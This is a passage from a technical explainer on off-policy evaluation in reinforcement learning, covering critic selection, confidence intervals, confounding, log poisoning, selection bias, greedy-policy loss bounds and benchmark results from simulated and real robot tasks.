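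Such a κ always exists when the logged data follow π's stationary distribution, but may not exist otherwise. In Fujimoto and colleagues' two-state example with one logged transition, the right side can be zero even when the critic's error is arbitrarily large. Weighting the records by the density ratio removes the condition, but the analyst then has to estimate that ratio.

### How well selection has worked

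Liu and colleagues tested methods for selecting a Q-function on 15 versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The versions differed in gravity or in random noise. One served as the true environment and supplied 3,200 logged transitions. The candidates were a target policy's Q-values in each version, computed by averaging 128 simulated runs from each logged situation. LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable method. Some others beat it in particular settings but failed badly when a different version served as the true environment.

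They also compared LSTD-Tournament with selectors that could query the simulators directly. If one simulator is correct, applying each simulator's Bellman operator to a candidate produces a short list that includes the true Bellman image, which solves the double-sampling problem. To the researchers' surprise, LSTD-Tournament generally did better, although it used less information.

Selection was hardest when the candidate simulators differed by an intermediate amount. If they are nearly the same, any choice gives a good estimate, and if they are very different, they are easy to tell apart using the logged data.

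van der Laan and colleagues reused the Hopper data and added DeepOPE, a benchmark in which they trained 60 FQE critics for each of 220 combinations of environment, log and target policy. The table gives the average absolute error in the estimated return. For Hopper it is in units of return, and for DeepOPE it is a fraction of the range of returns across the policies in each environment.

| Selection method | Hopper, main tests | Hopper, poor coverage | DeepOPE |
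|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise differences, unweighted | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.60 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.59 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalized differences | 3.09 | 8.04 | 0.60 |
| Squared one-step prediction error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.73 |

The newer methods clearly beat the squared prediction error, but on DeepOPE even the best selections were off by about 60% of the range between the best and worst policies. An error that large can easily reverse the order of two policies. This error may come from poor selection or from a lack of good candidates, since a selector can do no better than the best critic available. The Hopper candidates are exact Q-functions of slightly wrong simulators, so those tests don't include the regression errors found in learned critics.

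In separate tests, van der Laan and colleagues made sure that about one logged trajectory in ten or eleven came from the target policy. With this data, weighting by estimated density ratios reduced the average error further, but more accurate ratios didn't consistently improve the return estimates.

### Keeping every critic that fits the log

An analyst can report a range of returns instead of relying on one critic. The range runs from the lowest to the highest return predicted by any function in the class whose estimated Bellman error is below a threshold. If Q^π is in the class and the threshold allows for sampling noise, Q^π is one of these functions, so the range contains the true return.

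The interval is valid even without completeness. For Q^π, the best alternative predictor in the BRM loss is Q^π itself, so its loss is small apart from what the alternative predictor gains by overfitting. Without completeness, the loss can understate the Bellman errors of bad critics, so more of them are kept and the interval is wider.

In the machine example, suppose the log is unlimited, 5% of the records show a broken machine, and the threshold is a root-mean-square Bellman error of 0.1. The surviving critics' estimates of the return range from 3.07 to 7.45, which is the true return of 5.26 plus or minus the worst-case error of 2.19 found earlier. If the analyst also knows that values can't be negative, the lower end of the range rises to 4.72.

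The interval also widens, as it should, when data are missing. If the log contains no broken machines and values must lie between 0 and 10, the critics with zero Bellman error give returns from 5.26 to 10.

The interval can exclude the true return if Q^π is not in the class. Suppose the analyst believes that a broken machine can be repaired cheaply, and so allows only critics that assign it at least half the value of a working one. The same log then gives an interval of 6.90 to 10, which excludes the true return. Many critics in this class fit the log perfectly, so the analyst cannot detect the mistake from the log.

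### Intervals from critics and weights together

Jiang and Huang (2020), in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, build an interval from a class of critics and a class of weights. They start from the critic's estimate corrected with density-ratio weights, as in the previous section. Write L(w,f) for that corrected estimate with weights w and critic f. If f is Q^π, it equals the true return for any weights. If the critic class contains Q^π, the true return therefore lies between the smallest and largest values of L over that class, whatever w is. The analyst can search for the weights that give the tightest limits:

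upper limit = min over w of max over f of L(w,f),

lower limit = max over w of min over f of L(w,f).

Suppose the critics for the machine can take any values between 0 and 10, but the weights must be the same for every record. If 5% of the machines in an unlimited log are broken, the interval runs from 5.26 to 9.72. This interval is valid but wide, because a constant weight is far from the true density ratios. If the weights can differ between working and broken machines, both limits become 5.26.

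L also equals the true return for any critic if w is the true density ratio. With convex classes, the order of the minimum and maximum doesn't matter, so a correct weight class gives the same two limits with upper and lower swapped. The true return then lies between them if either class is correct, and the distance between them measures how wrong the other class is. If the upper limit exceeds the lower one, the weight class must lack the true ratio, but the critic class may be wrong too. If both classes are wrong, neither limit is reliable.

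Jiang and Huang derive these limits for exact averages, as if the log were unlimited. They show how to add an allowance for sampling error but consider it too loose to use in practice, so their experiments use resampling instead.

In *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zanette and Wainwright build sampling error into their intervals. The analyst chooses a set of test functions and keeps every critic in the class whose Bellman error, multiplied by each test function and averaged over the log, is zero to within sampling noise. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest return these critics predict. If the class contains Q^π, the interval contains the policy's true return with high probability, even without completeness. A poor choice of test functions makes the interval wider but doesn't invalidate it.

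Test functions serve the same purpose as Jiang and Huang's weights. In the machine example, a single constant test function again gives an interval of 5.26 to 9.72 with unlimited logged data. Adding a second test function that equals 1 for broken machines and 0 otherwise forces the value of a broken machine to 0, which shrinks the interval to the single value 5.26.

### Resampling the log

The bootstrap is easier to use because it needs no second function class. The analyst draws episodes at random from the log, with replacement, until the new log has as many episodes as the original, then runs FQE on it and records the estimate. The analyst repeats this a few hundred times and uses the spread of the estimates to form a confidence interval. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (Hao et al., 2021) proves that the method is accurate for large logs when FQE converges to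 the right answer, as it does with a complete linear class and good coverage.

The bootstrap measures how much the estimate would vary from one log to another, but not how far all those estimates are from the truth. In the earlier example, the critic ignores a machine's year of manufacture, and the true return is 3.57. With 10,000 records, 5% of them showing broken machines, the bootstrap interval runs from about 5.1 to 5.4, and more data would narrow it around the wrong value.

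### Hidden causes behind the logged actions

All of these methods assume that the log correctly shows what follows each action. This assumption fails under hidden confounding, when something missing from the log influenced both the choice of action and the outcome.

Suppose that at each step a working machine either runs smoothly, with a 0.95 chance of surviving the step, or rattles, with a 0.85 chance. The two conditions are equally likely, and the log doesn't record them. Operators always use setting A on smooth machines and setting B on rattling ones, although the setting itself has no effect. The logged survival rate under A is therefore 95%. For a policy that always uses A, a critic fitted to this log estimates a return of 6.90, but the true return is 5.26.

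No check on this log can detect the error. The critic's Bellman error is zero on both the training records and any held-out records, the log contains many examples of setting A, and importance weights based on the logged action frequencies also give 6.90. All the intervals described above would converge to 6.90 as the log grew.

Small distortions matter more in long tasks, for the same reason as in the simulation lemma. If confounding misplaces a share ε of the next-state probability at each of H undiscounted steps, the total error can be of order εH². *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik et al.) gives a worst-case error of this order for one model of confounding. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.001, the total error is at most about 0.2 for 20 steps and about 20 for 200 steps.

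An analyst who can bound the strength of the hidden influence can still report a range. If survival under A could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, the machine's return is between 4.26 and 6.90. The bound has to come from knowledge of how the operators made their choices, because every value in the range fits the log equally well.

### Tampered records

Someone who can alter the log can deliberately produce the same kind of invisible error. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo et al., 2022) presents a method for finding the small changes to a log that most distort the estimated return. In tests on healthcare and control data, such changes could cause large errors in many evaluation methods, including ones based on critics.

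Such changes do the most damage where the density ratio is largest. Suppose a log has 10,000 machine records, 500 of them from broken machines, and an attacker changes the reward from 0 to 1 in 100 of those 500. A critic fitted to this log values a broken machine at 2 instead of 0, which raises the estimated return from 5.26 to 6.21. Adding 1 to the reward in 100 working-machine records would raise the estimate by only 0.055.

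Held-out records from the same altered log don't reveal the error, because a fifth of the broken machines in them also appear to earn 1. A small sample of new records from a trusted source can reveal it. If a fifth of broken machines really earned 1, the chance that 20 broken machines all earned 0 would be about 1%.

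## What changes when the policy was trained or chosen using the critic?

When a policy was trained or chosen to have a high estimated return, that estimate is usually too high, because the search favours policies whose returns the critic overestimates. Error bounds for a fixed policy still apply if they hold for every policy the search could have returned, but a claim about typical errors doesn't carry over to the selected policy.

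### Picking the best-looking policy

Suppose an analyst estimates the returns of 100 policies that all have the same true return, and the errors in the estimates are independent and Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest one exceeds the true return by about 2.5σ on average because it has the largest of the 100 errors. The usual 95% interval, 1.96σ either side of the highest estimate, misses that policy's true return about 92% of the time.

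| Number of equally good policies | Winner's average overestimate | Chance that the usual 95% interval contains its true return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 10 | 1.5σ | 78% |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 8% |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | almost 0 |

Errors that all the candidates share don't affect which one is chosen. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, as might happen when all the critics are trained on one log, the winner's average overestimate drops from 2.5σ to 0.8σ. The shared part of the error is still in the estimate, but selection doesn't bias it upwards.

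Choosing by estimates is still worthwhile if the policies' true returns differ. Suppose the true returns also have a standard deviation of σ. The policy with the highest estimate among 100 is then 1.8σ better than the average candidate, and its estimate is 1.8σ too high. The analyst gets about 70% of the improvement the best policy would give, but expects twice the improvement they actually get.

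A guarantee that every estimate is within ε of the truth also covers the winner. Write Ĵ for the estimates, π̂ for the policy with the highest one and π* for the truly best candidate. Then

J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + ε ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + ε ≤ J(π̂) + 2ε,

so picking the best-looking policy loses at most 2ε. The loss gets that large only if the estimate is ε too low for the best policy and ε too high for the chosen one.

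The difficult part is making ε hold for all candidates at once. For the 100 Gaussian estimates, a joint 95% guarantee requires ε = 3.5σ instead of 1.96σ. Poor coverage can be a much bigger obstacle. Jiang and Xie's guarantee for choosing by BRM estimates uses the largest coverage coefficient among the candidates instead of a single policy's coefficient, so one poorly covered candidate can spoil the guarantee for the whole set. If each sequence of actions leads to its own state, as in a branching tree, no log can cover every policy well. With two actions and 20 steps, there are about a million paths, and the largest coefficient over all policies is at least a million for any log.

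### Acting greedily on a critic

A policy can also come directly from a learned value function. Let V*(s) be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s, and let V̂ be an approximation within ε of V* in every state. The greedy policy G takes the action with the largest r(s,a) + γE[V̂(s′)]. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) slightly tightened an earlier bound by Bertsekas on how far G's expected return can fall below V*.

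The proof needs only the state s where G loses the most. Call that loss L, the optimal action there a* and the greedy action g. Since g looks at least as good as a*,

r(s,a*) + γE[V̂(s′) | a*] ≤ r(s,g) + γE[V̂(s′) | g].

Replacing V̂ by V* changes each side by at most γε, and the left side then becomes V*(s):

V*(s) ≤ r(s,g) + γE[V*(s′) | g] + 2γε.

The greedy policy's own value is V^G(s) = r(s,g) + γE[V^G(s′) | g]. Subtracting it from both sides gives

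L ≤ 2γε + γE[V*(s′) − V^G(s′) | g] ≤ 2γε + γL,

and therefore

L ≤ 2γε/(1−γ).

At γ = 0.99 this is 198ε. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) extends the bound to problems where a risk measure replaces the average over next states.

A critic of state-action values can rank actions without looking ahead, so its errors enter the comparison without the factor γ. If the critic is within ε of Q*, the Q-function of the best policy, the same argument bounds the policy's loss by 2ε/(1−γ), or 200ε when γ = 0.99. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* set out this argument.

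When the critic evaluates a fixed policy, its error enters the estimate once, at the start. A greedy policy uses the critic to choose an action at every step, and each choice can lose up to 2ε in value.

Suppose the machine's operator can choose careful or careless running at each step, with γ = 0.9. The best policy is always careful, and the true values are 5.26 for a careful step and 4.79 for a careless one, each followed by careful running. If a critic underestimates the careful value by 0.24 and overestimates the careless value by 0.24, its estimates are 5.02 and 5.03, so the greedy policy is always careless. That policy's return is 3.57, which is 1.69 less than the best policy's, although no value in the critic is off by more than 0.24.

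The critic also overestimates the greedy policy's return, giving 5.03 instead of 3.57. Its estimate was accurate for running carelessly for one step and carefully afterward, but the greedy policy runs carelessly at every step. An equally accurate estimate of the greedy policy's own Q-function would have put its return between 3.33 and 3.81.

If a critic is within ε of Q*, its Bellman error for its own greedy policy is at most (1+γ)ε. By the telescoping identity, the greedy policy's estimated return can therefore be off by as much as (1+γ)ε/(1−γ). The error can come close to this bound. Suppose a machine never breaks and has two settings, one of which earns almost 2ε less per step, and the critic is ε too high for that setting and ε too low for the other. The greedy policy then chooses the worse setting and loses almost 2ε at every step, but the critic's estimate of its return is only about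 ε below the optimal return.

| What is accurate to within ε | Quantity at risk | Limit at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| A critic of Q^π, for a π fixed in advance | Error in π's estimated return | ε |
| Estimated returns of all candidates | Loss from picking the highest | 2ε |
| An approximation of V* | Loss from acting greedily | 198ε |
| A critic of Q* | Loss from acting greedily | 200ε |
| A critic of Q* | Error in the greedy policy's estimated return | 199ε |

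Large errors don't always lead to bad choices, because a greedy policy depends only on how the critic ranks the actions. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a critic equal to 100 times Q*. This critic is useless for estimating a return, but its greedy policy is optimal.

Jiang and Xie's version of the bound shows which errors do the damage. Let T be the Bellman operator that assumes the best-looking action at the next step. For a critic f with greedy policy π_f and an optimal policy π*,

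J(π*) − J(π_f) ≤ (1/(1−γ)) × ( E_{d^π*}[Tf − f] + E_{d^π_f}[f − Tf] ).

The first average is large if f is too low along the optimal policy's path, and the second is large if f is too high along the learned policy's path. An analyst can use a log to limit both only if it covers both paths. The analyst can hope the log contains good behaviour, but can't directly control where the learned policy will go.

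### How training turns ordinary errors into harmful ones

Bellman errors in the critic act like false rewards. A fixed policy encounters them only incidentally, but training a policy to maximize the critic's value steers it toward the positive ones.

Suppose that in each state ten actions are equally good and lead to the same next states, and that a coin flip decides whether the Bellman error at each state-action pair is +ε or −ε. With γ = 0.99, a policy fixed in advance that visits 10,000 states equally often has a typical error of ε in its estimated return. If the errors stay the same as the policy changes, training will find an action with error +ε wherever there is one, which is in 99.9% of states. Although the errors are random, the estimate of the trained policy's return is then 99.8ε too high, nearly the worst case of 100ε for Bellman errors of size at most ε.

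*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) describes how a critic's errors can build up in algorithms that alternate between improving a policy and re-estimating its Q-function from the same logged data. Each improvement favours actions the critic overrates. The next critic then passes their inflated values back to earlier states. Its training also often starts from the previous critic, which carries over that critic's errors. Errors are likely to be larger away from the data, so later improvements tend to move the policy further from it.

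They illustrate this with a grid that has one good state, with a reward of 1, and many bad states whose rewards average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that a bad state's average reward in the log is positive is 31% if the state appears once and 0.6% if it appears 25 times. In the run they show, with a log of 100 trajectories of 100 steps, the policy had its highest return after one improvement step, and further steps lowered the return by steering the policy towards overrated states.

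To look for the effect in a larger task, they trained a policy on a log from the simulated robot HalfCheetah. They followed 1,000 logged state-action pairs through training and ran each saved policy three times from each pair to estimate the true values. The critics used in training overestimated these values. Critics trained from scratch on independently sampled data to evaluate the same policies didn't show the same bias. This suggests that repeatedly reusing one log caused the bias, at least in this task.

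One remedy is to improve the policy only once, using a critic of the behaviour policy, whose actions the log covers. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' tests on logs from moderately good policies, this usually beat repeated improvement. On the Hopper robot, a single improvement scored 83.3 on the benchmark, compared with 54.2 for the alternating method. Repeated improvement did better on HalfCheetah when the log came from random actions (16.3 against 6.9), perhaps because such a log covers more actions and improving random behaviour only once gains little.

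### Evaluating with a separate critic

Critics trained on separate data help because their random errors did not affect which policy was chosen. The policy can therefore be treated as fixed in advance, and the bounds for a fixed policy apply again. In the example of 100 equally good policies, a fresh estimate of the winner is right on average, whereas the estimate used to select it was 2.5σ too high.

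The usual way to get separate data is to split the log. If errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, using half the log for each purpose makes the standard deviation of each estimate about 41% larger. This increase is small compared with the 2.5σ bias that splitting removes.

The second critic stays separate only if nobody uses its estimates to choose a policy or a setting. If the analyst ranks 100 policies with it and reports the highest estimate, that estimate will again tend to be too high, because it is likely to come from a policy that the critic overestimates. The same happens if someone tries several network sizes for FQE and keeps the one that gives the highest estimate. This is tempting because, as Jiang and Xie point out, using FQE to tune a learning algorithm leaves FQE's own settings untuned.

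Separate critics also share any gap in coverage, because both halves of the log come from the same behaviour policy. Suppose again that recording stops when a machine breaks, and that the operator can choose between careful running and a fast setting that earns 1.2 per step but has a 0.8 chance of surviving each step. At γ = 0.9 the true returns are 5.26 for careful running and 4.29 for fast running. If a critic extrapolates a value of 8 for a broken machine, it values careful running at 9.05 and fast running at 9.43, so training picks the fast setting. A second critic with the same network and starting values, trained on the other half of the log, may well extrapolate in the same way and give the same wrong estimate of 9.43.

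Brandfonbrener and colleagues' separate critics didn't share the training critics' upward bias, but their squared errors generally grew during training and tended to be larger for policies further from the behaviour policy. Fresh data from the behaviour policy provides little information about actions that it rarely takes.

### Choosing by a lower bound

An analyst can protect against poorly covered candidates by comparing lower bounds on their returns instead of estimates. Assume that L(π) ≤ J(π) for every candidate, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest L. One way to compute L, described earlier, is to take the lowest return predicted by any critic that fits the log. For any comparison policy π_c among the candidates,

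J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π_c) − L(π̂) ≤ J(π_c) − L(π_c).

The first step holds because L(π̂) is a valid lower bound, and the second because π̂ has the highest lower bound of all the candidates. Choosing π̂ over the comparison policy therefore loses at most the amount by which the bound understates the comparison policy's performance. Uncertainty about the other candidates, however large, doesn't affect this limit.

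Suppose one policy has a true return of 5 and an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.1, while 99 others have a true return of 4 and estimates with independent errors and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 99 estimates is typically about 6.5, so choosing the policy with the highest estimate almost always picks one of the worse policies. Suppose the analyst instead chooses by lower bound, subtracting 3.3 standard deviations from each estimate so that all 100 bounds hold together with 95% probability. The better policy's bound is then about 4.7 and the highest of the others is about 3.2, so the analyst picks the better policy.

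The argument requires all the bounds to be valid at the same time. If each of 100 bounds has a 5% chance of being too high, five will be too high on average, and picking the highest bound tends to select one of those.

In the fast-setting example, the lower bound assigns a broken machine the lowest value that fits the log, which is 0 if rewards can't be negative. The bounds are 5.26 for careful running and 4.29 for fast running, so the analyst correctly chooses careful running. But if the optimistic guess was right and a broken machine could be sold for 8, the fast setting would be better, and choosing by lower bounds would lose 0.38.

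The gain in theory is similar. Jiang and Xie choose the policy whose lowest estimated return among the surviving critics is highest. Their bound on the loss then grows with the square root of the comparison policy's coverage coefficient, instead of the largest coefficient among all candidates. If these coefficients are 4 and 10,000, the bound is 50 times smaller, other things being equal. The assumptions are also weaker, because the function class has to be Bellman complete only for the comparison policy, whose bound must be tight. It must still contain every candidate's Q-function to keep the bounds valid. If the log doesn't cover the best policy, the guarantee still holds against any good policy that it does cover.

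Jiang and Xie also describe a variant that uses lower bounds on the gain over a reference policy. If the reference policy is one of the candidates, its gain over itself is exactly zero, so the highest lower bound is at least zero. The chosen policy is therefore no worse than the reference as long as the bounds hold. The behaviour policy is a natural reference, since the log covers it. This choice suits a hospital or a company that mainly wants to avoid doing worse than it does now.

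Such bounds are hard to compute with neural networks, so many practical algorithms instead add a penalty based on the logarithm of π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) to keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy π_b. Jiang and Xie consider this a weak safeguard because the logarithm grows slowly. If π takes an action 1,000 times as often as π_b does, the logarithm is only about 6.9.

### Is choosing easier than evaluating?

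Choosing a policy seems to require less accuracy than evaluating one. If every estimate is 50 too high, the ranking is still correct. If all the candidates are equally good, any choice is right, even if their common return is hard to estimate.

Liu and colleagues prove that in the worst case, choosing between policies is still as hard as evaluating one. Suppose we have a reliable method for choosing between two policies and want to use it to estimate J(π). We add an artificial first step with two actions. One gives a known reward r and ends the episode, and the other gives no reward and starts the original process, where π takes over. The method's choice between them shows whether J(π) is above or below r, up to the method's margin of error. We then set r to the middle of the remaining range and repeat, halving the range each time. If returns lie between 0 and 100, seven choices narrow J(π)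 down to a range of less than 1. We can use the original log for every choice because we know the outcomes of the added step.

A method that chose well from little data would therefore also evaluate well from little data, which is known to be impossible without further assumptions. Liu and colleagues show that, with A actions and H steps, choosing a candidate within ε of the best requires at least on the order of Aᴴ⁻¹/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. With two actions and 20 steps, Aᴴ⁻¹ is about 524,000. Conversely, evaluating every candidate to within ε/2 is enough to choose one within ε of the best, by the 2ε argument above.

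In their experiments, FQE chose well on small control tasks when the logs covered all the candidates and there was enough data. Where it failed, the cause was often a single candidate with a highly inflated estimate, as one would expect when selecting the policy with the highest estimate. Using FQE only to shortlist ten policies, and then picking the one whose own critic had the smallest estimated Bellman error, worked more consistently than either method alone.

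The Atari results were much worse, although the researchers used one half of the data to train the candidates and the other half to choose among them. Neither FQE, the Bellman-error method, nor the combination consistently beat picking a policy at random. In a related test, they compared FQE estimates with the true performance of 90 policies per game. The rank correlation was 0.12 on Seaquest and 0.02 on Breakout, so the estimates ordered a pair of policies correctly about 56% and 51% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest poor coverage as a likely reason, since nobody had collected the data with these candidates in mind.

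## How accurate have critic-based estimates been in practice?

Critic-based estimates have come within 10% of the true return on some simulated and real robot tasks, where the log contained plenty of behaviour like the target policy's. With poorer coverage, they have often ranked policies in the wrong order, and in one test a critic rated a policy that never succeeds as highly as trained ones. Most of the evidence comes from simulators, where researchers can run the target policy thousands of times to find its true return.

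### Three measures of accuracy

The absolute error is |J_f(π) − J(π)|, which researchers usually average over several policies.

Rank correlation compares the order of the estimates with the order of the true returns. For N policies without ties it equals

1 − 6 Σ d² / (N(N² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a policy's rank by estimate and its rank by true return. The result is 1 if the two orders agree, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

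Regret@k is the true return of the best policy minus the best true return among the k policies with the highest estimates. This is how much return someone loses by running only those k policies in the real environment and keeping the best one.

Suppose policies A, B and C have true returns of 50, 45 and 40, and two critics estimate them.

| Critic | Estimates for A, B, C | Average absolute error | Rank correlation | Regret@1 |
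|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 too high for every policy | 80, 75, 70 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Small errors of both signs | 46, 47, 42 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 5 |

The constant bias gives the first critic a large absolute error, but it still ranks the policies correctly. The second critic is more than ten times as accurate, yet its estimates are highest for the wrong policy. A hospital checking whether a policy meets a minimum standard needs a small absolute error, while a team deciding which robot policy to try next needs only the ranking.

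### Which methods did best in simulation

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments. These ranged from small graphs with two-step episodes to Enduro, an Atari racing game with image inputs and 1,000-step episodes. The researchers ran each target policy 10,000 times to find its true return, and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

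Four of the estimators used importance weights alone. Eight were "direct" methods, which include FQE, learned dynamics models and learned density ratios. The other 21 were hybrids that combine a direct method with importance weights. The table shows how often some of the better methods came within 10% of the best result.

| Method | Share of conditions near the best |
|---|---|
| FQE with Thomas and Brunskill's partial correction (MAGIC) | 30.0% |
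| FQE alone | 23.7% |
| Learned density ratio for states | 19.0% |
| Multi-step version of FQE with the same partial correction | 17.3% |
| Multi-step version of FQE alone | 15.0% |
| Step-by-step weighted importance sampling | 4.7% |

No method was consistently the most accurate. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) did best when data were limited, and direct methods were more accurate than hybrids when the environment was random or the behaviour policy's probabilities were unknown. Hybrids did better with plenty of data, or when the critic could not represent the true values, for example because the recorded state left out relevant information. Learned dynamics models did well in small problems with a lot of data but were among the worst direct methods overall.

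These shares compare the methods with one another, so a method can be near the best and still be inaccurate. On Enduro, no direct method convincingly beat a plain average of the logged returns, which ignores the target policy.

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) covers harder control problems with continuous actions. In the first of its two groups of tasks, the logs came from agents that were still learning, so they contain both successes and failures. The target policies were trained offline on those same logs. The table gives medians over nine tasks in this group, at γ = 0.995. Rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed 200.

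| Method | Median absolute error | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model, predicting one state variable at a time | 9.7 | 0.90 |
| FQE, predicting the distribution of returns | 12.7 | 0.69 |
| FQE with squared loss, corrected with importance weights | 24.6 | 0.55 |
| FQE with squared loss | 27.9 | 0.70 |
| Dynamics model, predicting all state variables at once | 30.1 | 0.64 |
| Learned density ratio (DICE) | 31.4 | −0.11 |
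| Importance sampling | 44.3 | −0.17 |
| Learned density ratio (variational power method) | 46.2 | 0.01 |

The best dynamics model beat both versions of FQE here, unlike in Voloshin and colleagues' tests. The design of the dynamics model mattered at least as much as the choice between a model and a critic. The importance-weighted methods were at a disadvantage because the benchmark doesn't include the behaviour policy's probabilities, so the researchers had to estimate them from the log.

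Results varied widely between tasks, which the medians don't show. In a task where a robot arm inserts a peg, the distributional version of FQE had a typical absolute error of 12.7, but its rank correlation was −0.23. In one where a simulated humanoid runs, importance sampling had a rank correlation of 0.91, while FQE with squared loss had one of −0.02. Fu and colleagues found that where the distributional version did poorly, it severely overestimated bad policies. The best dynamics model failed by giving all policies similar values instead.

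### Policies that stay close to the data

The second group of tasks in the same benchmark has less convenient data. Its logs came from random actions, human demonstrations, experts or partly trained agents, and the target policies came from separate online training. The average rank correlation was 0.25, compared with 0.69 in the first group.

FQE with squared loss had the lowest absolute error and regret@1 in this group, but importance sampling and the corrected critic ranked policies better. In mazes where a four-legged robot receives a reward only at the goal, no method had a good absolute error. Results also changed considerably when the researchers swapped one log for another on the same task. (Van der Laan and colleagues drew on this group for their tests of selection among critics.)

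The two groups differ in tasks as well as data, so the gap between 0.69 and 0.25 doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues came closer in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), because they compared policies trained on the same logs by different algorithms. They trained 256 policies for each of ten simulated tasks and ran each one for 100 episodes to measure its return. The tasks included moving blocks with a robot arm and steering a 56-jointed humanoid using camera images.

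Two of the three training algorithms kept the policy close to the logged actions. One only imitated them, and the other also favoured those to which its critic gave high values. The third, D4PG, maximized the critic's value without this constraint.

The critics used during training overestimated nearly every policy, and D4PG's policies most of all. On the humanoid tasks, their estimates were highest for D4PG's policies, which actually performed worst. New critics, trained by FQE on the same log with the policy held fixed, overestimated much less. For policies from the two restrained algorithms, the FQE estimates had a rank correlation above 0.9 with actual performance on most tasks, but the correlation remained low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks.

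The choice of training algorithm can therefore determine whether the resulting policy can be evaluated offline. Paine and colleagues also ranked policies by the critic's average one-step prediction error, which worked poorly, as the earlier results on Bellman errors would suggest. They tested FQE mostly with one set of default settings. FQE's rankings changed little with the length of training, except that on one task the estimates for D4PG's policies eventually diverged.

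### When more data made the estimate worse

In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) tested whether good features are enough to keep FQE stable. For each of six standard control tasks, they trained a target policy online. They then used the outputs of the last hidden layer of its value network as fixed features, so a linear function of these features should represent Q^π well.

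Every log contained a million records from the target policy. The researchers added as many as two million records from a random policy, or one million from a weaker trained policy. They also chose the regression's regularization strength using the true error, which an analyst with only a log could not know.

The next table shows the root-mean-square value errors of least-squares temporal difference learning, the method behind LSTDQ, at 100 randomly chosen states. The true values at these states average 321 for Hopper and 337 for Walker2d.

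| Log | Error, Hopper | Error, Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million records from the target policy | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| Plus 0.5 million random records | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| Plus 1 million random records | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| Plus 2 million random records | 16.9 | 67.8 |

Adding data made the estimates five to eight times worse, even though all of the target policy's records were kept. Even in the last row, a third of the records come from the target policy, so the largest density ratio is about 3 and its square root about 1.7. The change in coverage alone is therefore unlikely to explain the larger errors. More probably, the linear function also had to fit states that π never visits, where the features could not represent the Bellman image, and this worsened the fit in the states π does visit.

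FQE failed more severely. The researchers tested it on 24 combinations of a task and a weaker policy whose records they added to the log. Its error exceeded 1,000 in nine of these combinations. The error was smaller than the true difference in return between the target and the weaker policy in only five, four of them on HalfCheetah. In some cases the error grew exponentially with each regression, as in the earlier two-state example.

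Wang and colleagues prove that FQE stays stable without completeness if, in every feature direction, the average squared feature at π's next step is less than 1/γ² times the average in the logged data. At γ = 0.99, the next-step average can exceed the logged average by only about 2%.

These experiments used fixed features and linear regression, so they don't show how often a network that keeps adjusting its features would diverge. The researchers point out that importance sampling with the correct weights would also have worked here, because at least 30% of the trajectories came from the target policy. Real logs rarely contain such a large share of target-policy trajectories.

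### Estimates checked against a real robot

Deng and colleagues' RoboFQE, which computes its estimate from recorded starting images, is one of the few critic-based methods that researchers have checked against results on a physical robot. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) describes offline validation of robot policies as less established than robot benchmark design.

Deng and colleagues used a small robot arm with two cameras for three tasks, each of which required stacking one coloured block on another. The log contained 150 human demonstrations and 100 runs of a policy trained to imitate them. The critic took its visual features from DINOv3, a large network pretrained on images. The log had no rewards, so a separate vision-language model labelled each episode a success or a failure from its last image.

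The researchers evaluated three target policies, none of which had contributed to the log. They then ran each policy 100 times per task and found success rates of 33%, 58.5% and 81%. With γ = 1, the return is the success rate. They also tested three world models, networks that generate video of what the cameras would show if the policy acted. A vision-language model judges whether the generated video ends in success.

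| Evaluator | Method | Relative error | Correlation with real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFQE | Learned Q-function | 7.5% ± 5.0 | 0.90 |
| Ctrl-World | Learned world model | 10.3% ± 10.2 | 0.49 |
| WorldGym | Learned world model | 17.8% ± 10.9 | 0.44 |
| Cosmos 2.5-AC | Learned world model | 24.5% ± 17.1 | 0.68 |

The critic's estimates of the success rate had a mean squared error of 0.0022, so they were typically off by about 0.047. A success rate measured from 100 runs has a standard error of 0.04 to 0.05 in this range, so the estimates were about as close to the measured rates as a rate measured from 100 runs typically is to the true rate.

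That result is good, but it comes from the method's developers and covers only three policies and three similar tasks. The method's margin over Ctrl-World is well within the uncertainty. Two of the target policies had trained on the demonstrations in the log, and the third on the same data, so their actions probably resembled the logged ones.

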